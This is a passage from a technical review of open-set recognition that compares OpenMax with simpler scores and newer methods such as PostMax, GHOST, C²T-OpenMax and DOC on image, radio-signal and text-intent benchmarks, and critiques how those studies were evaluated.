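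The small tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, have four known classes and 10 or 50 unknown ones. The three large tests are the ImageNet tests described earlier: dogs against devices, vehicles and food (easy), some dogs against other four-legged animals (middle), and mixed classes from the same broad categories (hard). Van den Bergh and colleagues used the version of OpenMax that measures cosine distances between features. They tuned its parameters separately for each network, which gives it a small advantage over two scores that have nothing to tune.

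The table shows the results for ordinary training, in percent. The last three columns give the correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | AUROC, maximum softmax | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, OpenMax | Rate at 1%, maximum softmax | Rate at 1%, maximum logit | Rate at 1%, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 94.5 | 63.8 | 72.5 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.6 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 54.2 | 61.1 | 58.4 |
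| ImageNet, easy | 95.3 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet, middle | 80.1 | 87.8 | 83.4 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet, hard | 86.4 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 20.9 |

OpenMax beat maximum softmax on both measures in every test except the hard one, where the two were almost equal. Maximum logit had a higher AUROC than OpenMax in four of the five tests and trailed by only 0.2 points in the fifth. On the hard test, OpenMax and maximum softmax both did much better than maximum logit at a false positive rate of 1%.

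The three ImageNet tests and five training methods give 15 comparisons. At a false positive rate of 1%, maximum logit was best in seven, and maximum softmax and OpenMax were best in four each. Where OpenMax was best, it beat the next best score by 0.2 to 2.6 points, while its largest deficit was 10.7 points. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single trained network, so a difference of less than a point is weak evidence that one score is better.

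These results still partly support replacing maximum softmax with OpenMax. On ImageNet, OpenMax was at most 2 points worse than maximum softmax at this false positive rate and up to 11.6 points better. Maximum logit was riskier, scoring up to 11.5 points higher than maximum softmax on the easy test but 4 to 7 points lower on the hard one.

Of the scores compared, only OpenMax can change which known class is predicted, and this lowered closed-set accuracy by 0.3 or 0.4 points on the ImageNet tests with ordinary training. The largest drop was 1.6 points, on the middle test with ARPL. The 11.6-point gain on the easy test therefore came from ranking known images above unknown ones more reliably, not from changing the predicted class.

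### A threshold chosen in advance

In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed a measure closer to practical use. The operator chooses a threshold using validation images, which include substitutes for the unknown classes, and applies it unchanged to the test images. Van den Bergh and colleagues used a version that gives the share of all test images the system handles correctly. Bendale and Boult used a very similar measure when they reported a gain of 4.3 points over softmax.

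| ImageNet test, ordinary training | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83.7% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Middle | 76.4% | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Hard | 78.2% | 78.1% | 78.0% |

OpenMax beat maximum softmax by 2.5 points on the easy test and 0.7 on the middle one, but did slightly worse on the hard one. Maximum logit did at least as well as OpenMax on all three. The original gain of 4.3 points is not directly comparable, because it was measured with a different network and mix of images, and half of the inputs to be rejected were fooling images.

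The biggest differences appeared on networks with an extra class for negative examples. On the middle test, maximum softmax handled only 65.2% of the images correctly, compared with 78.8% for OpenMax and 79.7% for maximum logit. Maximum softmax probably did worse because the network had learned to recognize the negative classes, so a lenient threshold was enough to reject them on the validation images but accepted too many images from classes the network had never seen. OpenMax and maximum logit both avoided most of this loss.

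### Networks on which OpenMax changed almost nothing

On the six ImageNet networks that had learned to give negative examples evenly spread probabilities or short feature vectors, the tuned version of OpenMax was almost the same as maximum softmax, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.2 points. Tuning selected a tail size η of 10, the smallest value available, for all six networks. With such a small tail, the outlier score stays near zero for almost every input, so OpenMax's Weibull step leaves the logits nearly unchanged.

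Even when every outlier score is zero, OpenMax differs from softmax because the unknown class still has a logit of 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. For the cat photograph from the first section, with logits of 5, 2 and 1, this lowers the top probability from 0.936 to 0.930. For the teapot, with logits of 1, −2 and −3, it lowers the top probability from 0.936 to 0.70. An extra output fixed at zero would therefore separate the cat from the teapot without distances or Weibull curves.

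This effect should be tiny on ImageNet. If a hundred logits average zero, their exponentials add up to at least 100, so adding 1 to the sum barely changes the probabilities. With only four known classes, as in the CIFAR tests, the effect could account for part of OpenMax's gain over maximum softmax. A comparison with softmax plus a fixed zero output would show whether it does, but none of the studies discussed here includes one.

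### Strict and lenient thresholds

Bisgin and colleagues had run the same three ImageNet tests two years earlier. Their results show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives results for ordinary training, and "none" means that no threshold kept the number of accepted unknown images that low.

| Test and score | AUROC | Correct classification rate at 0.1% false positives | The same at 1% | The same at 10% |
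|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, maximum softmax | 88.1% | 7.7% | 31.9% | 55.0% |
| Easy, maximum logit | 96.9% | 14.2% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| Easy, OpenMax | 92.0% | 27.9% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| Middle, maximum softmax | 77.3% | none | 18.9% | 44.0% |
| Middle, maximum logit | 85.2% | 4.3% | 28.0% | 50.1% |
| Middle, OpenMax | 75.9% | 8.3% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Hard, maximum softmax | 80.1% | none | none | 54.0% |
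| Hard, maximum logit | 83.6% | 8.4% | 21.1% | 51.9% |
| Hard, OpenMax | 81.0% | none | none | 54.6% |

On the easy test, the best score depends on what share of unknown images the user can tolerate being mistaken for known ones. When only one unknown image in a thousand could be accepted, OpenMax classified nearly twice as many known images correctly as maximum logit. At one in a hundred, OpenMax led by 5 points, and at one in ten, maximum logit led by 4. Maximum logit has the higher AUROC, which averages over all these settings, so a user who needed a strict threshold and looked only at AUROC would have picked the wrong method.

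On the middle test, OpenMax trailed maximum logit by more than 10 points at 1% and was also slightly worse than maximum softmax. Bisgin and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to the distances OpenMax uses. It compares each input only with examples of the same class, so it needs no assumption about what unknown classes look like, and it works well when they are far away. But distance does little to distinguish unknown animals that lie about as close to a class's average as its own members do.

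The Extreme Value Machine, mentioned earlier, also fits Weibull curves to distances between features, but it uses distances between examples of different classes. On the easy test at 1%, it named 30.7% of the known images correctly, slightly fewer than maximum softmax. Using a Weibull distribution is therefore not enough to produce OpenMax's gain on that test.

The two studies used the same classes, but closed-set accuracy on the easy test was 67.8% for Bisgin and colleagues' network and 77.4% for van den Bergh and colleagues'. On the more accurate network, OpenMax's lead at 1% shrank from 23.5 to 11.6 points over maximum softmax and from 5.1 to 0.9 points over maximum logit. This fits the earlier finding that better training can remove much of a method's advantage. But on the middle test, OpenMax did relatively better on the more accurate network, going from slightly behind maximum softmax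 to 2.7 points ahead and nearly catching up with maximum logit. The studies also tuned OpenMax to different targets, so network quality may not be the only cause of these differences. Either way, the ranking of these scores on one network does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

### Training with negative classes

Training with negative examples can help OpenMax by improving the features it uses. In Bisgin and colleagues' easy test, OpenMax performed best with a network trained to assign equal probabilities to the known classes when shown negative examples. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, OpenMax with this network correctly classified 36.2% of images from known classes, compared with 27.9% after ordinary training. On the same network trained with negative examples, maximum logit reached 21.1% and maximum softmax 17.0%.

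The distribution of scores gives some idea why. After ordinary training, OpenMax lowered the scores of most negative and unknown images but also drastically lowered those of many known images. On the network trained for even probabilities, most unknown images already had low scores, and OpenMax reduced the number of exceptions without lowering the scores of the known images.

On the middle test, the same training raised OpenMax's result at 1% from 17.3% to 26.5%, about the same as maximum logit's 26.6%. On the hard test, OpenMax (29.1%) and maximum softmax (29.4%) were almost equal on this network, and maximum logit was lower (25.5%).

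Van den Bergh and colleagues did not find the same benefit on the easy test. Training for even probabilities lowered OpenMax's result at 1% from 65.0% to 62.4%, while maximum logit's rose from 64.1% to 73.1%. The tuning had nearly disabled OpenMax on this network, so the features could hardly have helped it. On the middle test, adding a class for negative examples helped OpenMax more, raising its result from 24.5% to 33.6%, just above maximum logit's 33.0%.

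Training with negative examples can also make known classes harder to recognize. Van den Bergh and colleagues describe a "magnitude collapse" in networks that learn short feature vectors for negative examples. If those examples resemble a known class, the network shortens the vectors of that class too, and the known and unknown images overlap in feature space. They reproduced the problem using handwritten digits as known classes and letters as negative examples. The digit 1 looks like the letters i and l, and the share of 1s that the system both accepted and classified correctly fell as low as 58.1%. An extra class avoids the collapse because the network also needs long feature vectors to give that class a high probability.

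### Near and far unknown classes in OpenOOD

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an enlarged version of the benchmark mentioned earlier. None of these researchers worked on OpenMax, PostMax or GHOST. They sorted the unknown images into a near group, which is harder to detect, and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, they sorted the image collections by how hard they were for existing methods to detect.

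The table gives the AUROC in percent. The figures for the first three sets of known classes are averages over three trained networks.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 81.1 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
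| 200 ImageNet classes | Near | 83.3 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Far | 90.1 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 74.8 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.3 |

OpenMax was worse than maximum softmax on all four near groups, by up to 3.9 points. It was better on three of the four far groups, although one of those gains was only 0.1 points. Maximum logit beat OpenMax in seven of the eight rows, and the difference in the remaining row is well within the variation between training runs.

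The last two rows are closest to the original experiment because they use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. OpenMax scored 4 points higher than maximum softmax on the far images and 1.3 points lower on the near ones. Maximum logit scored 4.3 points higher than maximum softmax on the far images and no lower on the near ones.

Temperature scaling, another simple method, divides all the logits by one fitted number before softmax. It beat OpenMax on every near group and on two of the four far groups. Zhang and colleagues list the same closed-set accuracy for OpenMax as for the unmodified classifier, so their results don't reflect the changes OpenMax makes to the predicted class. They also found that no method was consistently best across the benchmarks.

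### Distances without a Weibull curve

Bendale and Boult never tested a version of OpenMax that keeps the distances from the class averages but drops the Weibull curves. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test. Boult, who co-invented OpenMax, also co-wrote that paper.

COSTARR is based on the idea that a network's last layer discards useful evidence. To compute a class's logit, the layer multiplies each feature by a weight, and many of these weights are close to zero. An unknown object can have very unusual features that those weights suppress, so its logit looks normal. COSTARR therefore measures the cosine similarity of both the original and the weighted features to the average of the winning class, and multiplies the result by the rescaled highest logit.

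To see which parts mattered, Rabinowitz and colleagues also ran a version that uses only the similarity between an input's features and the class averages. It has no Weibull curves, no logits and no tail size. They measured the area under the curve of correct classification rate against false positive rate, which averages over all thresholds. With ResNet-50, the network that Bisgin and colleagues also used, the results were:

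| Unknown images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Similarity to class averages only | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.773 |
| NINCO (hand-checked objects) | 0.664 | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.736 | 0.760 |
| Textures | 0.664 | 0.609 | 0.740 | 0.755 |

The plain similarity beat both maximum softmax and maximum logit in all four rows, and again on two newer networks. The class averages, which OpenMax also uses, therefore carry information that neither score captures, and a system can use that information without extreme value theory. The comparison did not include OpenMax, so a Weibull curve might still have improved the results.

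Rabinowitz and colleagues, who include OpenMax co-inventor Boult, write that OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine failed to do much better than a good closed-set classifier. They offer no new evidence for this, but cite Vaze and colleagues, who retrained maximum softmax and did not do the same for OpenMax. *GHOST*, another paper Boult co-wrote, cites Bisgin and colleagues for the claim that both methods are less effective than some simple baselines. That is true of Bisgin and colleagues' middle test, but on their easy test OpenMax beat both simple scores at strict thresholds.

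### PostMax and GHOST

PostMax and GHOST both start from the highest logit, keep the network's predicted class, and correct the logit for something unusual about the features.

PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector. If two inputs both have a highest logit of 10 but feature vectors of length 20 and 40, their corrected logits are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second looks more like an unknown. PostMax then converts the corrected logit to a probability with a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard choice in extreme value theory for values above a high threshold. It fits one rising curve for all classes, which cannot reverse the order of two inputs, so any improvement in AUROC over maximum logit must come from the division.

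The division relies on unknown inputs having longer feature vectors than known ones. Cruz and colleagues observed this on large modern networks but acknowledge that earlier studies with few classes found the opposite. They suggest multiplying instead of dividing then. Rabinowitz and colleagues object that neither pattern is reliable, even across classes within the same network.

GHOST assumes that each feature roughly follows a bell curve within each class. For every class, it stores the average and standard deviation of each feature, again using only correctly classified training examples. For a new input, it calculates how many standard deviations each feature is from its average in the predicted class, ignoring the sign, and adds up the results. The score is the highest logit divided by this sum.

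Suppose a class has two features with averages of 4 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An input with features of 6 and 1 is a Euclidean distance of 2 from the average, while one with features of 4 and 1.2 is only 0.2 away, so the first looks much more unusual by this measure. GHOST divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation before adding them. The sum is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second, because the second feature hardly varies in this class. If the highest logit is 10 for both inputs, dividing it by these sums gives scores of 10 and 5.

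GHOST requires no choice of tail size or distance measure. Its developers also argue that a single mislabelled training image can dominate a Weibull fit but has little influence on an average and a standard deviation. However, GHOST shares a weakness with OpenMax in that its score depends on the zero point of the logits. For example, if the highest logit is −2, doubling the sum it is divided by raises the score from −0.4 to −0.2, so the more unusual input looks more familiar.

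Van den Bergh and colleagues compare other methods directly with OpenMax. The table shows how many points each method scored above or below OpenMax after ordinary training.

| Test | AUROC, PostMax | AUROC, GHOST | Rate at 1% false positives, PostMax | Rate at 1% false positives, GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −3.2 | −39.7 |
| CIFAR+50 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −46.8 |
| ImageNet, easy | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
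| ImageNet, middle | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.0 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet, hard | +2.3 | +2.2 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

Both methods clearly outperformed OpenMax on the middle ImageNet test, where maximum logit had also done better than OpenMax. GHOST also did much better than OpenMax on the easy test at a strict threshold. On the hard test, both methods had a higher AUROC than OpenMax but a lower correct classification rate at 1%, as did maximum logit. On the small CIFAR tests, GHOST did much worse than OpenMax at the strict threshold, although their AUROCs were almost the same.

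GHOST's results on ImageNet suggest that a per-class model of the features is useful and doesn't need a Weibull curve. They don't isolate the effect of the Weibull step, though, because GHOST also uses a different distance measure from this version of OpenMax and takes into account the length of the feature vector, which cosine distance ignores. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that scores sensitive to this length generally did better on networks trained without negative classes.

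### Do the probabilities match the frequencies?

The formal argument for OpenMax doesn't guarantee that its probabilities match observed frequencies, a property called calibration.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet on six classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. They compared a threshold on the highest probability with OpenMax, before and after temperature scaling, and chose the temperature using held-out images from the known classes. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Lower is better for both.

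| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, before and after scaling | Brier score, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 83.2% | 0.069, 0.011 | 0.255, 0.244 |
| Threshold, with unknown classes | 60.3% | 0.346, 0.230 | 0.814, 0.647 |
| OpenMax, with unknown classes | 63.2% | 0.335, 0.197 | 0.841, 0.703 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the calibration error when there were no unknown classes. With unknown classes included, OpenMax's confidence was still off by an average of 20 percentage points after scaling, down from 33. One likely reason is that the temperature was chosen using only known classes, so it could not correct for overconfidence on unknown ones.

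OpenMax made more correct decisions than the threshold, but its probabilities were no more reliable overall. Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with two other networks and with photographs of house numbers. This gave six combinations of network and dataset, each tested before and after scaling. OpenMax had the lower calibration error in six of these twelve comparisons and the worse Brier score in all twelve.

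The Brier scores should be read with some caution because Lyu and colleagues estimate the probability of "unknown" by multiplying together 1 minus the probability of each known class. With six softmax probabilities, this product is at most about 0.33, reached when all six are 1/6, so the estimate can never express more than moderate confidence that an input is unknown. It is unclear whether they also used this estimate for OpenMax, which has its own "unknown" output. The calibration errors are easier to interpret, and they don't support reading an OpenMax probability of 0.7 as a 70% chance.

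### Scoring OpenMax by its own decision

One possible objection is that most of these comparisons don't use OpenMax's own decision about whether an input is unknown. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs, and both Bisgin and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues rank them by the probability of the top known class, without checking whether "unknown" is more probable.

Scoring inputs by the probability of their top known class can lead to different decisions from OpenMax's original rule. Suppose OpenMax gives one input a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.50 for "unknown", and another input 0.35 for "cat", 0.10 for "unknown" and the rest split among less likely known classes. With a low enough threshold ε, the original rule rejects the first input and accepts the second. The first input has the higher top known-class probability, so no single threshold on that probability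 can reject the first input and accept the second.

This reply is a partly valid objection to AUROC, and the results of Lyu and colleagues support it slightly. They measured accuracy with "unknown" as a possible answer, and OpenMax was more accurate than the threshold in all six combinations, by up to 2.9 points. But they don't report how they chose the threshold, and a poor choice could explain a gap of that size.

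The reply also doesn't explain why OpenMax does worse than maximum logit when both use a threshold chosen in advance. To make up the difference, OpenMax's own rule would have to be considerably better than a threshold on the top known class. A simple, direct test would run OpenMax with its original rule, count the unknown images it accepts, and set the thresholds of maximum softmax and maximum logit to accept the same number. The best method at that number of accepted unknowns is the one that classifies the most known images correctly.

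## Studies on radio signals and text

Researchers have also applied OpenMax to radio signals and text, with little change to the Weibull step. In the studies below, ordinary OpenMax often did no better than simpler methods. The largest gains came from better training, cleaner data or better-chosen examples for the Weibull fit.

### Recognizing a radio transmitter

*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) explains how a receiver can recognize a device without a password or key. Small manufacturing differences in parts such as the oscillator and the power amplifier leave traces in every signal. These traces are too slight to disturb communication but can identify the transmitter. The system has to identify registered devices and reject all others, which could belong to an attacker.

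Walls and other objects reflect the signal, so the receiver picks up several overlapping copies, and the same device's signal can look different in another room. Researchers often add simulated reflections and noise to the training signals to prepare the network for new locations.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C²T-OpenMax*, argue that these simulated signals can harm OpenMax. The network may classify a distorted signal correctly but with little confidence, and OpenMax then uses it for the class average and perhaps for the Weibull fit. They make two changes:

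- During training, they add a penalty, called center loss, that pulls each example's features toward the center of its class. It is half the average squared distance from the center, multiplied by 0.005 and added to the usual classification error.
- Before fitting, they keep only correctly classified examples to which the network gives a probability above 0.8. They recalculate the mean activation vector (MAV) from these and fit the Weibull curve to the largest 5% of the distances.

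Suppose the network correctly classifies 1,000 signals from one device. Of these, 950 lie within a distance of 4 from the average, and 50 low-confidence ones lie between 6 and 10. Those 50 make up the largest 5% of the distances, so the curve starts to rise near 6, and a signal from an unregistered device at a distance of 5 gets an outlier score of about 0. If screening removes the 50 signals and the average hardly moves, the new tail ends at 4 and the same signal scores close to 1. But OpenMax would then also reject a genuine signal at a distance of 6.

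### What each change contributed

The test data are public recordings of WiFi devices at nine locations over about a year. The training data came from two locations, P1 and P2. The table gives the percentage of signals handled correctly, with 15 known devices and 4 unknown ones. ARPL, described earlier, is a training method that learns a point for each class to represent everything outside that class.

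| Location | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | ARPL | C²T-OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1–P2 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| P3 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| P4 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| P5 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| P6 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
| P7 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| P8 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| P9 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 84.6 |

Ordinary OpenMax was no better than maximum softmax. It scored higher in three of the eight rows and lower in five, and the gap was never much more than a point. C²T-OpenMax beat ordinary OpenMax in every row, by up to 21 points at P5 but by less than a point at P4, where reflections are severe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that strong reflections distort the features and logits in ways that neither change can correct.

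They tested the two changes separately with 12 known and 7 unknown devices:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenMax | 83.6% | 0.902 |
| With center loss | 88.3% | 0.953 |
| With screening | 90.7% | 0.975 |
| With both | 95.9% | 0.991 |

Screening leaves the network unchanged, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the large rise in AUROC must come from the choice of examples used for the average and the Weibull fit. The gain from center loss is harder to attribute, because more compact classes could also help maximum softmax, and the comparison doesn't include maximum softmax with center loss. It also doesn't include a version that keeps the screened averages but drops the Weibull curve.

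### Drone signals and generated unknowns

In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to recognize the type of a drone or its controller, rather than the individual device. They convert each 3-millisecond piece of signal into an image of its frequencies over time. Their data have 20 known classes, including one for background signal, and 5 unknown classes.

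Gao and colleagues' method, IG-OpenMax, modifies Generative OpenMax. As in Generative OpenMax, the examples of the unknown class are generated signals that a first network misclassifies, but the generator makes each one from the code of a single known type instead of a mixed code. Gao and colleagues then freeze the layers that compute the features and retrain only the classification layer, whereas Generative OpenMax trains a whole new classifier on its examples. Finally, they apply the Weibull step.

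They argue that when the whole network retrains, it learns to tell generated signals from real ones. The generated signals then form their own cluster and provide little information about real unknown drones. Their feature plots show this separate cluster with Generative OpenMax, whereas with the frozen layers the generated signals overlap almost completely with the real unknown ones.

The effect on the results was modest. All three methods in the table use the same design of feature extractor.

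| Method | Known signals named correctly | Unknown signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Generative OpenMax | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| IG-OpenMax | 95.1% | 96.1% |

The published rates imply 250 test signals for each unknown type, or 1,250 in total. IG-OpenMax therefore rejected 28 more unknown signals than OpenMax, and Generative OpenMax rejected 9 fewer than OpenMax. Gao and colleagues used only one division into known and unknown types, so the ranking could change with another. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Their paper repeats the faulty formula for the revision weight, and the results are meaningful only if their code doesn't follow it.

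Cleaning the data had a much larger effect than the choice of method. Drones transmit intermittently, so some pieces of a recording contain only background noise. Without a step that removes the weakest pieces, IG-OpenMax rejected only 65.0% of the unknown signals. The features also mattered, as it rejected 91.3% when a plain image network replaced the study's own design. The study reports no results for maximum softmax or for the retrained network without the Weibull step, so it can't show whether the Weibull step was necessary.

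One of the unknown types, the Skydroid T10 controller, came from the same manufacturer as a known type, the Skydroid T12. IG-OpenMax still rejected 98.8% of the T10's signals as unknown, which suggests that two products from one manufacturer can be easy to tell apart by their radio signals.

### Newsgroup posts and product reviews

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) compared OpenMax with DOC, their own method for classifying text. DOC replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. It rejects a document if every class's probability is below that class's threshold. The threshold is the larger of 1 − 3σ and 0.5, where σ measures how far the probabilities of the class's own training documents spread below 1. If σ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.7.

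The study used posts from 20 newsgroups and Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product. It trained on a quarter, half or three-quarters of the classes, tested on all of them, and averaged the results over ten random choices of training classes. The table gives the F-measure, in percent, averaged over the known classes and the "unknown" class. The older method cbsSVM is based on each document's similarity to the class centers.

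| Collection | Known classes | cbsSVM | OpenMax | DOC with all thresholds at 0.5 | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 25% | 59.3 | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Newsgroups | 50% | 70.1 | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Newsgroups | 75% | 72.0 | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Reviews | 25% | 55.7 | 41.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Reviews | 50% | 61.5 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Reviews | 75% | 58.6 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

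OpenMax was far behind DOC when most classes were unknown, but much closer when most were known. With every class known, the networks classified about equally well. Softmax scored 91.9 and 69.2 on the two collections, and DOC scored 92.6 and 69.8. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the systems handle unknown documents, although DOC's different training may also have helped it handle them.

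### Unknown requests to a chatbot

A dialogue system has to recognize what a user wants, such as a replacement card, and notice requests it can't handle. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, tested OpenMax on this task with BERT, a pretrained language model. They used banking queries with 77 intents, a mixed collection called OOS with 150, and programming questions from StackOverflow with 20 topics. Their method, EliDecide, learns an ellipsoid around each known class and rejects inputs that fall outside all of them. The scores are again average F-measures in percent, over five runs.

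| Collection | Known classes | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | DOC | EliDecide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 25% | 50.7 | 56.2 | 62.1 | 77.8 |
| Banking | 50% | 69.0 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| Banking | 75% | 83.1 | 84.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| OOS | 25% | 51.4 | 64.9 | 72.3 | 84.5 |
| OOS | 50% | 78.0 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| OOS | 75% | 84.3 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 38.1 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 84.4 |
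| StackOverflow | 50% | 62.3 | 69.7 | 64.9 | 87.1 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 76.2 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 88.0 |

OpenMax beat maximum softmax in eight of the nine rows. But both used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and OpenMax tends to reject more inputs at the same cut-off, so stricter rejection could explain much of the difference. With a quarter of the classes known, DOC led OpenMax by at most 7.4 points, compared with 46.6 on newsgroups. On StackOverflow, OpenMax beat DOC in two of the three rows.

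Neither OpenMax nor DOC worked well when few classes were known. With 5 known StackOverflow topics and 15 unknown ones, a system that rejected every question would be right about 75% of the time. OpenMax was right 38.5% of the time and DOC 38.9%, while EliDecide reached 90.7%.

The default settings may have been especially unsuitable here. Zou and colleagues set α to 10, but the test had only five known topics, so OpenMax presumably revised the logits of all five. Revising negative logits can make OpenMax accept an outlier.

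The exception in the table is OOS with three-quarters of the intents known, where OpenMax scored almost 10 points below maximum softmax. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. In an earlier study of the same collection, *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020), OpenMax had a lower F-measure than maximum softmax on known requests (73.1 against 82.6) but a higher one on unknown requests (76.4 against 59.1). The tail size of 20 may explain part of the loss, because it covers at least a fifth of each intent's 100 training sentences. It can't explain all of it, because the same tail size caused no such loss with half the intents known.

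Newer papers don't always contain new results for OpenMax. The nine OpenMax accuracies in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) are identical to those in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022). In *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024), two of the StackOverflow scores listed for OpenMax are the ones Zhang, Xu and Lin had reported for another method, DeepUnk.

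### Tuning without unknown examples

Shu and colleagues object that OpenMax needs validation examples from unseen classes to tune its parameters, and Zhang, Xu and Lin make the same objection. It applies to the grid search that Bendale and Boult recommend, but OpenMax can run without that search. Both groups of critics ran it with default settings, including a tail size chosen for photographs, so their results show how OpenMax performs on text without tuning.

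Shu, Xu and Liu, who developed DOC, later tuned OpenMax's tail size on images of handwritten characters. In *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018), they tried sizes up to 2,000 on characters from four validation classes, and 1,000 worked best. In a test with 33 known and 10 unknown classes, this setting raised the share of unknown characters that OpenMax rejected from 7% to 24%. Their DOC-based network rejected 47% with its default setting.

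On ordinary digits, however, the tuned OpenMax rejected only 4% of the unknown images. This is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of about 98% in Neal and colleagues' image benchmark, which also used six known and four unknown digits. Shu and colleagues describe tuning only the tail size, so OpenMax may have ranked the images well here too but used a poor cut-off for rejecting them.

Part of the objection applies to any method with an adjustable threshold, and Zhang, Xu and Lin also raise it against maximum softmax. Examples of known classes can be used to measure how many known inputs a threshold rejects, but not how many unknown ones it accepts. The best threshold also depends on how many unknown inputs arrive, as Zou and colleagues showed on OOS with spherical boundaries. With a quarter of the intents known, spheres that enclosed 97.5% of each class's training examples scored higher than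 spheres that enclosed all of them (83.2 against 80.1), but with three-quarters known, the larger spheres scored higher (89.3 against 87.0).

A developer can tune without outside data by holding out a few known classes and treating them as unknown, though this leaves fewer classes for training. Another option is to choose the threshold that rejects a fixed share of known inputs, such as 5%.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose the rejection threshold of C²T-OpenMax using only the accuracy on known devices, and the system handled 95.9% of the signals correctly in the test with seven unknown devices. This is good evidence that OpenMax can be tuned without unknown examples. However, they don't fully explain the rule they used. Raising the threshold can only turn accepted signals into rejected ones, which never improves accuracy on known devices, so they must have either allowed some loss of accuracy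 or chosen the highest threshold that caused none. They also don't explain how they chose the confidence limit of 0.8 or the 5% tail.

Other studies do use unknown examples. Gao and colleagues picked the tail size that best balanced results on known and unknown drones in a validation set, but they don't say which unknown types it contained. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), which includes OpenMax as a baseline on industrial control data, puts a fifth of the examples from each unknown class into the validation set, so these classes are negative classes. Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope requests to set the width of their method's boundaries, but they took the OpenMax figures they list from a study that kept unknown classes out of validation. This gives their method an advantage unrelated to its design.

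The same caution applies to every OpenMax result in this section, because each comes from researchers proposing another method or an improved version of OpenMax. Zou and colleagues at least ran all the methods on the same platform and language model, but took the OpenMax settings from a released implementation.

### Recorded data and live use

The text studies use existing collections of documents and queries, the radio studies use recordings, and none reports a live deployment. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues note that a working system should identify devices in real time, although many papers run this step offline. They also warn that a transmitter's frequency shifts quickly as it warms up, so a system that relied on frequency could reject a registered device.

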